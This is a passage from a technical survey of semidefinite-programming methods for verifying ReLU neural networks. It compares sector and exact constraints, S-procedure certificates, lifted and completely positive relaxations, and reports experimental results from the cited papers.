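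A sector centred away from the origin can exclude all but one linear gain. Yin and colleagues use such sectors for loops that settle at a nonzero state, and draw the two bounding lines through another point of the activation function's graph. For ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1, lines from the point (1, 1) to the rest of the graph have slopes between ½ and 1. The resulting sector requires y = 1 at x = 1, so it excludes every linear gain except k = 1. Lines from the point (−1, 0) have slopes between 0 and ½, and the resulting sector excludes every linear gain except k = 0.

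Taken together, the two offset sectors require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

These inequalities describe the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph over this interval. The linear-gain argument does not apply to the offset sectors because together they contain both sign inequalities.

### Is the solver to blame?

A semidefinite program may find no certificate because the solver ran into numerical trouble or because the S-procedure failed to prove a valid implication. In those cases, a more precise solver or additional valid constraints might succeed.

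If a gain network violates the property, the solver's failure to find a sector-only certificate is the correct result, because such a certificate would also prove the property for the gain network, where it is false. For the |x| network, the certificate proves f ≥ −1, and the gains k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 1 attain −1, so no sector-only certificate can prove a tighter bound. Proving one requires a different description of ReLU.

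Gyotoku and colleagues showed how to automate this diagnosis for feedback loops with slope-restricted functions. Their stability test searches for multipliers that satisfy a matrix inequality. The dual problem has a solution exactly when no such multipliers exist, so each failed test gives a dual solution to examine. The main part of that solution is a positive semidefinite matrix. If this matrix has rank one, it equals a vector times its own transpose, and the vector contains a state of the loop and a post-activation for each neuron. The pre-activations follow from the loop's linear equations.

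Under an additional condition on signs, they prove that some function with slopes between 0 and 1 passes through all these input–output pairs and the origin, and they construct one by joining the points with straight segments. With this function in the loop, the state they found is a nonzero equilibrium, so a loop that starts there stays there instead of returning to zero. The stability test failed correctly, because the loop is not stable for every function in the class.

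If the matrix has a higher rank, the theorem is inconclusive. Even when it yields a destabilising function, that function need not be ReLU. The ReLU loop may still be stable, but proving this requires a constraint that the destabilising function violates.

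## How do the exact constraints enter an S-procedure certificate?

A certificate is a weighted sum of constraints, so the exact form enters it as three terms per neuron, each with its own multiplier. Fazlyab and colleagues worked out the construction for feedforward networks, and the entries of their matrix inequality show what each constraint contributes.

### Three multipliers for one neuron

Give the equality y(y − x) = 0 the multiplier λ, the inequality y ≥ x the multiplier ν, and y ≥ 0 the multiplier η. The multipliers ν and η must be nonnegative, while λ may have either sign. Every pair on the ReLU graph then satisfies

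2λy(x − y) + 2ν(y − x) + 2ηy ≥ 0,

because the first term is zero whatever λ is, and the other two are nonnegative. The factor 2 only keeps fractions out of the matrix. With v = (x, y, 1), the left side equals vᵀQv for this symmetric matrix Q:

| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0 | λ | −ν |
| **y** | λ | −2λ | ν + η |
| **1** | −ν | ν + η | 0 |

The entry in row y and column y is the coefficient of y². Each off-diagonal entry appears twice, so the two entries λ together give 2λxy.

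The sector version keeps only λ and requires λ ≥ 0 because its constraint is an inequality. The last row and column of Q are then zero.

Although the equality permits a negative λ, a network certificate can often make no use of one.

### Why the vector needs a 1

The sign inequalities are linear, but each term of vᵀQv is a product of two entries of v, so y can appear on its own only as y times the final entry, 1. Without that 1, only x², xy and y² remain, and these take the same values at (x, y) and (−x, −y). Any constraint built from these three terms that holds at (1, 1), a pair ReLU produces, also holds at (−1, −1), where y is negative. Such a constraint therefore cannot express y ≥ 0.

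Fazlyab and colleagues therefore append the constant, which they also need to represent biases and output limits. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) instead keeps the purely quadratic form and captures the signs by multiplying nonnegative signals together.

### Assembling the matrix inequality

For a layer of neurons, Q keeps the same pattern. Lemma 3 of Fazlyab and colleagues replaces λ with a matrix T that has the λᵢ on its diagonal, and replaces ν and η with vectors. The lemma also allows terms that link pairs of neurons, which this section omits unless they change a conclusion.

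Suppose a network has one hidden layer, with x₁ = W₁y₀ + b₁ and f = W₂y₁ + b₂, and the goal is to prove that cᵀf ≤ d for every input in the box l ≤ y₀ ≤ u. The input determines the pre-activations x₁, so the whole proof can use the vector z = (y₀, y₁, 1).

The box contributes the sum of 2γᵢ(y₀ᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − y₀ᵢ) over the input coordinates, with multipliers γᵢ ≥ 0. Each product is nonnegative exactly when its coordinate lies in the allowed interval. Let M_in be the matrix for which zᵀM_in z equals this sum. One could also multiply the bounds of different coordinates, but Fazlyab and colleagues found in their computations that these extra products did not tighten the result.

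The neurons contribute vᵀQv with v = (x₁, y₁, 1). Substituting W₁y₀ + b₁ for x₁ gives v = Ez, where the block rows of E are (W₁, 0, b₁), (0, I, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The neurons' contribution is therefore zᵀM_mid z, with M_mid = EᵀQE.

The property contributes 2(cᵀf − d). This is a linear function of y₁, so its matrix M_out has nonzero entries only in the last row and column. The certificate is a choice of multipliers for which

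M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

meaning that the sum has no positive eigenvalue.

If z comes from a run of the network on an allowed input, then zᵀM_in z is nonnegative because the input lies in the box, and zᵀM_mid z is nonnegative because the neurons are ReLUs. The matrix inequality makes the sum of these two terms and 2(cᵀf − d) at most zero, so cᵀf ≤ d, which is the property to be proved. The inequality can also be written as an identity like those in the previous sections, with d − cᵀf equal to a weighted sum of constraints plus squares.

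The entries all depend linearly on the multipliers and on d, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest d that has a certificate. Solving this program for several directions c encloses the possible outputs in a polytope, a region with flat sides.

For a deeper network, z contains the post-activations of every layer, and each layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs. The matrix has one row for each input and each neuron, plus one for the constant. The exact form uses three multipliers per neuron and the sector form uses one, but the matrix is the same size in both.

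Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, showed that combining the constraints into one family in this way loses nothing, because requiring the inequality to hold for every allowed choice of multipliers is equivalent to imposing y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0 separately. They describe the approach as the dual view of Raghunathan and colleagues' approach, in which the unknown is a lifted matrix of products instead of a set of multipliers.

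### One neuron on the interval from −1 to 1

The smallest example has one neuron, x between −1 and 1, and output f = y. To prove y ≤ d, the solver must choose multipliers that make the negative of the sum positive semidefinite. Its rows are

(2γ, −λ, ν), (−λ, 2λ, −(1 + ν + η)) and (ν, −(1 + ν + η), 2d − 2γ).

Take γ = ½, λ = 1, ν = η = 0 and d = 1. The rows become (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1), and the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, so the certificate is valid. As an identity it reads

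2(1 − y) = (1 − x²) + 2y(x − y) + (1 − y)² + (x − y)².

The sector condition alone therefore proves y ≤ 1. No smaller bound holds, because ReLU outputs 1 at x = 1. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is (1, 1, 1), whose entries are x = 1, y = 1 and the constant 1.

For a lower bound, the property is −y ≤ d. Replacing x by −x and y by −y in the identity gives

2(1 + y) = (1 − x²) + 2y(x − y) + (1 + y)² + (x − y)²,

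which proves y ≥ −1. A sector-only certificate cannot do better. The input constraint and the sector term do not change when both signs flip, so a proof of y ≥ −0.9 would turn into a proof of y ≤ 0.9, which is false. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is now (−1, −1, 1). It corresponds to the pair (−1, −1), which lies in the sector but not on the ReLU graph, and so it identifies the false pair that holds the bound down.

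In the lower-bound problem, the entry that couples y to the constant is 1 − ν − η. Setting η = 1 and every other multiplier to zero makes the whole matrix zero at d = 0, which proves the true bound y ≥ 0. In the upper-bound problem, the corresponding entry is −(1 + ν + η). Since ν and η cannot be negative, they can only increase the magnitude of this entry, so they help with the lower bound but not the upper bound.

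The sector term can also produce the sloping upper edge of the triangle relaxation. On this interval,

1 + x − 2y = ½(1 − x²) + 2y(x − y) + ½(1 + x − 2y)²,

so y ≤ (x + 1)/2. For this neuron, then, λ supplies the upper edge of the triangle, and ν and η supply the two lower ones.

### When can λ be negative?

In none of these proofs is λ negative, and there is a general reason. If a symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue, its diagonal entries cannot be positive either. Consider the diagonal entry for one neuron's post-activation yᵢ, which is the coefficient of yᵢ² in the sum:

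- M_in involves only the inputs and the constant, so it adds nothing.
- M_out is linear in the post-activations when the property is linear, so it adds nothing.
- M_mid adds −2λᵢ from the neuron's own equality. In a deeper network yᵢ also enters the next layer's constraints, but there it is multiplied by the next layer's post-activations or by the constant, never by itself.

The entry is therefore −2λᵢ, and the matrix inequality forces λᵢ ≥ 0 even though the equality allows a multiplier of either sign. So for a linear output property, with no bounds on the hidden neurons and no terms linking neurons, the equality and the sector inequality give the same best bound. In this setting, any improvement of the exact form over the sector condition comes from the sign inequalities.

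Khalife and colleagues therefore lose nothing here by writing the exact form with an inequality and requiring all its multipliers to be nonnegative.

The same holds if we bound the outputs with an ellipsoid instead of a flat surface. In Fazlyab and colleagues' work on random inputs, the property is that a sum of squares of the outputs is at most 1. This adds a nonnegative amount to the diagonal entry, and λᵢ has to be large enough to cancel it.

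**Bounds on the post-activation.** The restriction loosens when the analyst adds an interval for y itself. If p ≤ y ≤ q, the product (y − p)(q − y) is nonnegative, and a multiplier D ≥ 0 lets the certificate use it. This adds −2D to the diagonal entry, which becomes −2λ − 2D, so λ can now go down to −D. For example, with p = 0 and λ = −D, the two terms combine into

Dy(q − y) − Dy(x − y) = Dy(q − x).

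The y² terms cancel and leave a product of the post-activation and the distance of x from the upper limit.

A case where this improves a bound is a neuron with x and y both between 1 and 3. Suppose the certificate has no sign inequalities and has to bound y − x from below. The sector condition admits the pair (3, 1), so it cannot prove more than y − x ≥ −2. With the equality, the identity

y − x + 1 = ½y(y − x) + ¾(y − 1)(3 − y) + ¼(x − 1)(3 − x) + ¼(x + y − 4)²

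proves y − x ≥ −1. The first term on the right uses λ = −½ and is zero on the ReLU graph. Under the sector condition the term could be negative, and the proof would fail.

The improvement is real but easy to surpass, since a certificate that includes ν proves y − x ≥ 0 in one step. Once the sign inequalities are included, allowing a negative λ does not necessarily improve the bound.

**Quadratic properties.** There are also statements that the sign inequalities cannot replace. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the claim is y(y − x) ≥ 0. With the equality this is trivial, since λ = −1 turns the constraint into the claim. Now allow only the sector inequality and the two sign inequalities. These imply the claim, because the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. But the S-procedure adds constraints and never multiplies them together, and the best it can prove is y(y − x) ≥ −¼,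 by

y(y − x) + ¼ = ¼(1 − x²) + (y − x/2)².

No other multipliers give a smaller d. If a certificate proves y(y − x) ≥ −d, the remainder after subtracting the constraint terms must be a sum of squares. This remainder is γx² + (1 + λ)y(y − x), plus linear terms and the constant d − γ. Its quadratic part is nonnegative only if γ ≥ (1 + λ)/4, so γ ≥ ¼ because λ ≥ 0. The constant must also be nonnegative, so d ≥ γ ≥ ¼. The multipliers ν and η affect only the linear terms, so they cannot relax either requirement.

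So two descriptions can admit exactly the same pairs and still differ in what we can prove from them with the S-procedure. They don't differ in this way for linear properties of the kind above, where the equality's extra freedom can't be used, but they can for quadratic properties.

Terms that link neurons also loosen the restriction, because they add negative amounts to the diagonal entries. An individual λᵢ may therefore be negative even without bounds on y. Vahedi Noori and colleagues study such terms systematically.

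### Neurons that are always on or always off

Before solving the semidefinite program, Fazlyab and colleagues run interval bound propagation, which uses the input intervals to compute bounds on each neuron, one layer at a time. For example, if inputs a and b are between −1 and 1, the pre-activation x = 2a − b + 4 is between 1 and 7. The neuron is therefore active for every allowed input, and its output is y = x.

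The local version of the constraints relaxes the sign conditions on the multipliers for neurons known to be always on or always off. For an always-on neuron, y ≥ x holds with equality, so ν may have either sign. For an always-off neuron, y ≥ 0 holds with equality, so η may have either sign. An undecided neuron keeps the original sign conditions. In the [1, 3] example, a positive ν imposes y ≥ x and a negative ν imposes y ≤ x, so allowing both signs encodes the equality y = x.

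The quadratic constraint changes as well. Write it as (y − αx)(y − βx) = 0, with α = 0 and β = 1 for an undecided neuron, α = β = 1 for one that is always on, and α = β = 0 for one that is always off. Its contribution to the certificate is

−2λ(y − αx)(y − βx) = −2λy² + 2λ(α + β)xy − 2λαβx².

The y–y entry is −2λ in all three cases. For a whole layer, the y–y block is therefore −2 times the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ, plus the contribution of any terms linking neurons. Lemma 4 as printed in the journal version omits the λᵢ from this block, although the sum in the paper's appendix includes them.

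An implementation of the method needs the block derived here, which includes the y² term. Without that term, an undecided neuron would contribute 2λxy. With λ = −1, this equals −2 at x = y = 1, a pair that ReLU produces, so a certificate containing it would no longer prove anything.

An always-on neuron contributes −2λ(y − x)² to the sum. A large positive λ makes the sum strongly negative for any vector with y ≠ x, so in the limit the matrix inequality has to hold only where y = x. For an always-off neuron, it likewise has to hold only where y = 0. The solver then treats either neuron almost as a linear map.

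Khalife and colleagues get that result directly by deleting always-off neurons from the weight matrices and replacing always-on neurons with the identity. They apply the ReLU constraints only to the undecided neurons, which also makes the matrix smaller.

### What the certificates achieved in experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the full method, which they call DeepSDP, on randomly generated ReLU networks. In their main comparison, the networks had ten inputs, one output and between one and five hidden layers, with 100 networks for each depth. Each input could vary by 0.2 around 1. The table gives the average upper bounds on the output, where smaller is better.

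| Hidden layers | Exact optimum | Fazlyab and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

Mixed-integer programming finds the exact optimum by searching over the on/off patterns. This took 0.04 seconds on average with one hidden layer and 26 seconds with two. DeepSDP's bounds exceeded the optimum by about 5% with one layer and 24% with two. For deeper networks, its bounds were far below those from linear programming, by a factor of almost 14 at five layers, but the paper gives no exact values to show how close they were to the optimum.

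Both semidefinite methods in the table use the exact form, so something else must explain the 18% difference between them at five layers, probably the constraints linking neurons. In a separate test with ten neurons per layer, adding these constraints tightened the bounds, most clearly in deep networks. Linking neurons within a single layer had not visibly helped.

The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of the sign inequalities, because no column uses the sector condition alone. The evidence that they help is the algebra above and examples such as the |x| network.

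DeepSDP and the semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues had similar running times. With one layer, DeepSDP took 0.8 seconds and the other program took 0.6. With five layers, they took 165 and 208 seconds, respectively. An earlier version of the paper compared them on wider networks with a single hidden layer. With 1,200 neurons, the program of Raghunathan and colleagues took about 2.6 times as long as DeepSDP, and with 1,600 it ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes. DeepSDP handled up to 5,000 neurons on the same machine.

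Brown and colleagues later compared the methods on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, again using mixed-integer programming to find the true answer. Fazlyab and colleagues' certificates were sometimes exact, while Raghunathan and colleagues' never were. Results on networks this small are weak evidence about practical ones, but the two methods rank in the same order as in the table.

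In one experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every time step to choose its action. They used 6,284 states of an unstable system with two state variables as training data. The control signal had to stay between −1 and 1, so they added two more layers that clip the network's output. Because these layers also use ReLU, the same certificate covers the clipping.

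They then looked for a box of states that the closed loop never leaves. For each candidate box, they solved one semidefinite program per side to bound where the state can be after one step. If all the bounds lie within the box, a state that starts in the box never leaves it. The largest box they found allowed each state variable to range from −0.65 to 0.65, while the limits on the state were −5 and 5. The experiment does not show how much of the gap between these ranges comes from the proof method and how much from the controller.

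More recently, Khalife and colleagues (2026) tested the exact form on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, a standard benchmark. They applied it neuron by neuron, with interval bounds on x and y but no links between neurons. On each of the five outputs, the resulting intervals were about half as wide as those of α-CROWN, a widely used verifier based on linear bounds. For the first output, the average width was 182, compared with 373 for α-CROWN. The semidefinite solver took about 8.3 seconds per bound, or about 83 seconds for the ten bounds of one network, whereas α-CROWN took 3.1 seconds per network.

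## How much of the exact graph survives in the lifted relaxation?

In an S-procedure certificate, the unknowns are the multipliers. Raghunathan and colleagues instead kept the neurons' values as the unknowns and searched for the worst output the exact form allows. To make this search convex, they replaced each product of variables with a new variable.

### Products as matrix entries

For one neuron, the products of 1, x and y fill a symmetric matrix P, the lifted matrix:

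| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | x | y |
| **x** | x | X | Z |
| **y** | y | Z | Y |

For an actual input–output pair (x, y), X = x², Z = xy and Y = y², so the matrix equals vvᵀ with v = (1, x, y). It is therefore positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the first. Conversely, any positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in the top left corner comes from a single pair (x, y).

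In these variables, the exact constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and Y = Z are linear. The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u are equivalent to (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0, which becomes X ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Only the rank condition is nonconvex. Raghunathan and colleagues drop it, require only that P be positive semidefinite, and maximise the output with an SDP. Every run of the network still corresponds to an allowed matrix, so the SDP's maximum is never below the true worst case. For a whole network, P has one row for the constant and one for each input and each neuron.

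A matrix P of higher rank describes a random pair (x, y) instead of a single one. For any allowed P, some random pair has averages of x, y, x², xy and y² equal to the entries of P, because a matrix can hold such averages exactly when it is positive semidefinite. If P has rank one, the pair is fixed. Without the rank condition, each constraint therefore has to hold only on average instead of for every pair.

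This explains why, in the previous section, the sector inequality and the two sign inequalities could prove only y(y − x) ≥ −¼ for x between −1 and 1. Suppose the pair is (1, ½) or (−1, −½), each with probability ½. The averages are x = y = 0, X = 1, Z = ½ and Y = ¼. They satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and Y ≤ Z, even though y is negative in one pair. They also give Y − Z = −¼, the same bound.

### Duality with the S-procedure

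A certificate for f ≤ d is an identity that equates d − f to a sum of constraint terms and squares. If we average both sides over the random pair that an allowed matrix P describes, the constraint terms are nonnegative because P satisfies the constraints on average, and the average of the squares is also nonnegative. The average of f is therefore at most d for every allowed P, so no certificate can prove a bound below the maximum of the lifted relaxation.

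Two problems related in this way are called duals. Azuma and colleagues state the lifted problem whose dual is the certificate search of Fazlyab and colleagues. Each multiplier in the certificate corresponds to one linear constraint on P: λ to Y = Z, ν to y ≥ x and η to y ≥ 0. The best certified bound equals the relaxation's maximum if both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. Other conditions also suffice, but some condition is necessary because a semidefinite program and its dual can have different optimal values.

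The two groups' programs are not exact duals because they use different constraints. For example, Fazlyab and colleagues, unlike Raghunathan and colleagues, include slope constraints between neurons. With the same constraints, though, the choice between multipliers and lifted matrices affects the computation more than the bound.

### One neuron on an interval

How much of the ReLU graph does P preserve? The constraint Y = Z fixes the average of (y − x/2)², because

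Y − Z + X/4 = X/4.

The square of an average never exceeds the average of the square. So the averages x and y satisfy (y − x/2)² ≤ X/4, which gives

(x − √X)/2 ≤ y ≤ (x + √X)/2.

This is the completed square from the sector condition with X in place of x². The sector inequality Y ≤ Z gives the same two limits. The sign inequalities then replace the lower limit with max(0, x), which is exact.

The upper limit exceeds the correct output by (√X − |x|)/2. This excess is zero when X = x² and grows with X, so the relaxation needs a good upper bound on X. Raghunathan and colleagues reach the same conclusion geometrically, by treating x and y as vectors and showing that y lies on a circle with x as its diameter. Their experiments agree. When they left out the constraints that bound the squares of the hidden neurons' outputs, the method failed on more than 90% of the images.

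On the symmetric interval −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the input constraint is X ≤ 1, so the upper bound is y ≤ (x + 1)/2, the same edge that the certificate in the previous section gave. Together with the sign inequalities, this bound gives the triangle relaxation, which has area ½ and is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU graph on this interval.

Without the sign inequalities, y can lie anywhere between (x − 1)/2 and (x + 1)/2 for x in [−1, 1]. This region is a parallelogram of area 2 with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). It is the smallest convex set that contains the part of the double wedge over this interval. The sign inequalities therefore remove three quarters of the area that the sector condition leaves.

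**Other intervals.** If l is negative and u positive but they are not equally far from zero, the upper limit is

y ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

The limit equals 0 at x = l and u at x = u, matching ReLU at both endpoints. Between them it is concave, so it lies above the upper edge of the triangle unless l = −u. On [−1, 3] at x = 1, for example, X can be as large as 5 and the limit is (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The triangle gives 1.5, and the exact ReLU output is 1.

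Integrating the difference shows that the curve adds an area of (l + u)²/12 to the triangle's area of −lu/2. The sector condition alone leaves an area of ⅔(l² − lu + u²).

| Interval | Triangle relaxation | Lifted, exact form | Lifted, sector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| [−1, 3] | 1.50 | 1.83 | 8.67 |
| [−1, 9] | 4.50 | 9.83 | 60.67 |

On [−1, 9] the lifted relaxation leaves more than twice the area of the triangle, which linear programming gets from three inequalities.

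The entries of the matrix that gives 1.618 are averages over two correct ReLU pairs, one at x = √5 with probability 0.72 and one at x = −√5 with probability 0.28. Their average x is 1 and their average y is 1.618. The relaxation admits −√5 ≈ −2.24, which is outside the interval [−1, 3], because the input constraint also has to hold only on average. On [−1, 1], the same construction uses x = 1 and x = −1, which are both allowed, and gives the triangle.

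The relaxation leaves some slack even for neurons that are always on. If x is between 1 and 3, it allows outputs up to (2 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.12 at x = 2, where ReLU gives exactly 2. Khalife and colleagues remove this slack by replacing such neurons with the identity.

The simplest repair for undecided neurons is to add the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite program. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, by Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, combines linear cuts with a semidefinite relaxation. Brown and colleagues explain that this work added the cuts because the original relaxation sometimes gave looser bounds than the triangle.

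The cut corrects the averages of x and y but not those of their products. On [−1, 3], the point x = 0, y = 0.75 lies on the upper edge. The only distribution on the ReLU graph with these averages puts probability ¾ on (−1, 0) and ¼ on (3, 3), so the average of (y − x)² is 0.75. Even with the cut, the relaxation allows a matrix that gives 1.5 for this average. The gap does not affect a linear property of one neuron, but in a network the next layer's constraints use these products.

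### Several neurons at once

For one neuron, the triangle is never worse than the lifted relaxation. The lifted matrix is useful for networks with several neurons because it also contains the products of different variables, and these products connect neurons that share inputs.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs a and b and two neurons, y₁ = ReLU(a + b) and y₂ = ReLU(a − b). Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the goal is to bound y₁ + y₂ from above. The true maximum is 2. The sum is 2a when both neurons are on, and a + b or a − b when only one is.

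Both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so the triangles give y₁ ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 and y₂ ≤ (a − b + 2)/2. Then y₁ + y₂ is at most a + 2, which can be as large as 3.

For the lifted relaxation, let X₁ and X₂ be the entries for (a + b)² and (a − b)². The formula for one neuron gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ a + (√X₁ + √X₂)/2.

Either X₁ or X₂ alone could be 4, but their sum is also at most 4 because (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2a² + 2b². So √X₁ + √X₂ is at most 2√2, and the bound is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which a suitable matrix attains. This removes more than half of the gap between the triangle bound and the true value.

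The lifted relaxation's advantage over linear programming can grow with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues bound the sum of the outputs of a layer with m neurons, d inputs between −1 and 1, and random weights of +1 or −1. They prove that linear programming gives a bound of at least md/2, while the lifted relaxation gives at most a constant times m√d + d√m with high probability. If m = d, the linear programming bound grows at least as fast as d², and the lifted bound grows at most as fast as d^1.5.

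On trained networks, the lifted relaxation's gain over linear programming depended on the training method. Two networks for classifying handwritten digits each had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. One was trained to keep the linear-programming bound small, and for a typical input only 20% of its hidden neurons could switch between on and off. On this network, the lifted relaxation failed to certify 20% of the images and linear programming failed on 22%. The other network was trained to limit gradients, and 75% of its hidden neurons could switch. There the lifted relaxation failed on 20% of the images and linear programming on 97%. This is what the geometry suggests, since linear programming loses precision only at neurons that can switch.

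### The completely positive formulation

The lifted relaxation loses precision because its constraints hold only on average. Brown and colleagues found a convex formulation in which the constraints hold for every outcome.

Treating the negative part w = y − x as a separate variable turns the exact form into y ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and yw = 0. The lifted matrix P now contains all pairwise products of the y's, the w's and the constant 1. It also has a row for the slack (the amount by which the inequality holds) of each inequality that defines the input set.

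The new requirement is that P be completely positive:

P = Σ vₖvₖᵀ, where no vector vₖ has a negative entry.

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of this form if the vectors may have negative entries, so complete positivity adds only the requirement that the entries be nonnegative. Each vₖ represents one possible outcome of the random network run. The square of its entry for the constant is the probability of that outcome, and dividing vₖ by that entry gives the neuron values.

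Three kinds of constraint now hold for every outcome:

- **Equations between layers.** Brown and colleagues impose each linear equation together with its square. If a quantity has average c and its square has average c², its variance is zero, so it equals c in every outcome.
- **Input bounds.** The slack of each bound is nonnegative in every outcome, because no vₖ has a negative entry.
- **Complementarity.** The average of yw is zero. Since y and w are both nonnegative in every outcome, no positive product can offset a negative one, and yw is zero each time.

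Every outcome is therefore an actual run of the network on an allowed input. The average of a linear function of the output over such runs cannot exceed its largest value in a single run, so the optimal value of the convex problem is the true worst case.

This theorem requires a linear output property and a bounded input set defined by linear inequalities. Boundedness rules out vectors vₖ whose entry for the constant is zero. Such vectors would have zero probability but still contribute to the products. The theorem does not require P to have rank one.

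Verification is still hard with this formulation, because optimising over completely positive matrices is itself computationally hard. The formulation is useful because it puts the difficulty in a single condition, which a verifier can relax in steps. The first step requires P to be positive semidefinite with nonnegative entries. This is equivalent to complete positivity for matrices with at most four rows, but weaker for larger ones.

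### What the extra products add

For one neuron, a few products are enough to recover everything. The bounds on x give y(u − x) ≥ 0 and w(x − l) ≥ 0. Write V for the entry that stands for w². Since yw = 0, the two inequalities become

Y ≤ uy and V ≤ −lw.

These inequalities exclude the matrix that gives the value 1.618 on [−1, 3], because the second inequality requires V ≤ w and that matrix has w = 0.618 and V = 1.382.

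Every matrix that satisfies the exact form and both inequalities is an average of correct ReLU pairs inside the interval. The average takes x = Y/y with probability y²/Y, x = −V/w with probability w²/V, and x = 0 otherwise. The two probabilities add up to at most 1 because P is positive semidefinite, and the two inequalities keep the values of x between l and u. So the products restore the triangle and the correct limits on the averages of x², xy and y², which the linear cut left too loose.

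The reformulation-linearisation technique is a general method that multiplies linear inequalities in pairs and replaces the products with matrix entries. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) adds cuts of this kind step by step to a layer-by-layer semidefinite relaxation. The share of cases certified rose from 35% to 70% on handwritten-digit networks with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% on those with about 10,000.

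For neurons i and j, the slope constraint of Fazlyab and colleagues is (yᵢ − yⱼ)(wᵢ − wⱼ) ≤ 0. Because yᵢwᵢ and yⱼwⱼ are zero, it reduces to yᵢwⱼ + yⱼwᵢ ≥ 0. It therefore imposes part of the condition that P have no negative entries, which may explain why slope constraints tightened the bounds in the previous section.

Brown and colleagues tested how much each constraint contributes, using the 100 random networks with ten hidden neurons from their comparison. Their relaxation with nonnegative entries was often exact, while the typical errors of the earlier methods were orders of magnitude larger. Removing the nonnegativity condition raised the relative error to between 243 and about 51,000, which makes the bound useless. Removing the squared equations between layers gave relative errors between 63 and about 40,000. The earlier methods also lack some of these constraints, but their errors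 were much smaller than these because they include bounds on individual neurons.

### When the bound is exact anyway

A relaxation can be larger than the triangle and still give the right maximum, because the highest point may be one that both regions share. Suppose we want the largest y for x between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. The correct answer is u. The upper limit of the lifted relaxation also reaches u at x = u, and since it is concave, u is its maximum if the curve is not falling there. Its slope at x = u is

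½(1 + (l + u)/(2u)),

which is nonnegative exactly when l ≥ −3u. On [−1, 3], then, the maximum is correct even though the limit at x = 1 is too high. On [−5, 1] it is not. There the limit peaks at x = 0.25 with y = 1.125, while the true maximum is 1.

Azuma and colleagues study this question for networks with one hidden layer. For one neuron, they prove that the relaxation is exact if the centre of the input interval is at least minus the bias, which for a weight of 1 means l + u ≥ 0. For the maximum of y, the weaker condition l ≥ −3u is enough. They extend their result to a layer with interval bounds on its inputs and a diagonal weight matrix, where each neuron has its own input and the problem splits into single-neuron problems.

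The paper also states that the relaxation is always exact for one layer when the input set is an ellipsoid. This claim appears too strong. An interval is a one-dimensional ellipsoid, so the bound of 1.125 on [−5, 1] is a counterexample unless the theorem includes a further condition. The paper is purely theoretical and has no experiments that might have revealed such a case.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, considers the different problem of finding the smallest change to a clean input x̂ that brings the output within a tolerance ρ of a target t. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of this change. Zhang calls the relaxation tight if the optimal lifted matrix is unique and has rank one, in which case the attack can be read from the matrix's first row.

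For one neuron, the relaxation is tight exactly when

ρ ≥ |t| or ρ < t/(1 − min(0, x̂/t)).

With t = 1 and a negative x̂, the relaxation is loose when ρ is between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. For example, if x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.75, the output has to reach 0.25, so the input must move to 0.25, a distance of 1.25. The relaxation also allows a random attack that moves the input to 0.5 with probability 7/12 and leaves it at −1 otherwise. The output misses the target by 1 when the input stays at −1, but the smaller error in the other case brings the average squared error to exactly 0.75², which meets the constraint. The root-mean-square distance of this attack is only 1.15, compared with 1.25 for the exact problem.

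For a whole layer with weight matrix W, Zhang gives sufficient conditions. The relaxation is tight if the clean input already meets the target, or if

ρ < t_min/(2(1 + κ)) and every clean pre-activation is within t_min²/(2ρκ) of its target.

Here t_min is the smallest target output and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞, which becomes large when the neurons' weight vectors are nearly linearly dependent. In practice, this favours small tolerances and targets that the network can produce.

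Brown and colleagues object to Zhang's definition of tightness, which requires a rank-one solution, because a relaxation can give the right bound without one. They construct a small network that attains its minimum output, −2, at all four corners of a square of inputs. Their relaxation also gives −2 up to numerical error, but its solution is a rank-four mixture of the four corners, so it is loose by Zhang's definition.

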